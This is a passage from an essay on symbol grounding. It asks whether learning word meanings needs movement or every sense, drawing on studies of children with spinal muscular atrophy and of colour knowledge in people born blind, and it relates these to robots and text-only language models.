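Some children learn language without being able to walk or handle much. Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles but usually leaves intelligence unaffected. In *Toddling into language*, Sieratzki and Woll (2002) studied children with the disease aged 18 to 35 months. Their vocabularies were normal, and in one respect their grammar was ahead of their age. They were unusually quick to add regular endings to irregular words, as in "goed", a mistake that shows a child has learned a rule.

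The researchers offered two explanations in a message to a linguistics mailing list, *motor impairment and language*. Learning to move may compete with learning language, so a child who does less of one can do more of the other. The child may also learn grammatical rules with the same mechanism that other toddlers are using to learn physical skills.

More recent results, from children with the most severe common form of the disease, are less encouraging. Brusa, Buchignani and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive language and social communication abilities in children with spinal muscular atrophy*, asked the parents of 15 children which of 396 words their children could say. All the children had received new drugs that let them live longer. Thirteen could say some words, but their scores were below the normal range.

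| Start of symptoms | Children | Median words spoken | Average movement score (out of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 3 months | 7 | 4 | 43 |
| From 3 to 6 months | 8 | 298 | 41 |

The two groups could move about equally well, so mobility can't explain the enormous difference in vocabulary. The second group included older children, which probably explains some of the difference. The disease also weakens the muscles used for speech, and most of the children needed a feeding tube and help with breathing. These children may understand many words without being able to say them. The review *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* describes an Italian study in which 81% of babies with this form of the disease had normal comprehension at eight months.

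Children with cerebral palsy vary much more, and some never come to understand language. But the brain damage that causes cerebral palsy can also affect language directly, so these children are weaker evidence about what movement contributes.

Walking and skilful handling therefore don't seem necessary for learning what words mean. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a robot has to practise grasping cups before "cup" can mean anything to it. It is less of a problem for Harnad, because a child with weak muscles still looks at things, turns away from them, and can ask for a drink and find out whether it is the right one.

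### What people born blind know about colour

Blindness removes a sense rather than a way of acting. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size. Their answers agreed substantially with sighted people's on everything except colour.

The blind participants seem to have worked out an animal's appearance from what they knew about its kind and where it lives. They might give a bat the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird, for example. If they had been remembering what sighted people told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

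In a 2021 study of colour knowledge by Bedny and colleagues, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But they understood just as well that two bananas are more likely than two cars to be the same colour. The two groups also made similar judgments about objects they had never heard of, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants evidently knew what sort of property colour is and how it depends on the kind of object.

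Blind people already have many words with direct links to the world when they learn about colour from language. This weakens the comparison that a defender of text-only models could draw between them and a model that has only language. Blind people have eaten bananas, ridden in cars, and felt the difference between fur and feathers. When they learn that ripe bananas are yellow, only "yellow" stands for something they can't perceive. This is close to Harnad's account of how a person learns about zebras from a description, whereas a text-only model receives every word in the way a blind person receives "yellow".

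Children with weak muscles can see, hear and feel, and blind people can hear, touch and move. Both usually grow up with people who talk to them and respond to what they do. Their success in learning language shows that a learner can do without one source of experience when others are available, so a robot's words aren't empty just because it has no sense of touch or can't walk. It doesn't show that a learner could do without all of these sources. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned the word "water" by feeling water run over one hand while her teacher spelled the word into the other.
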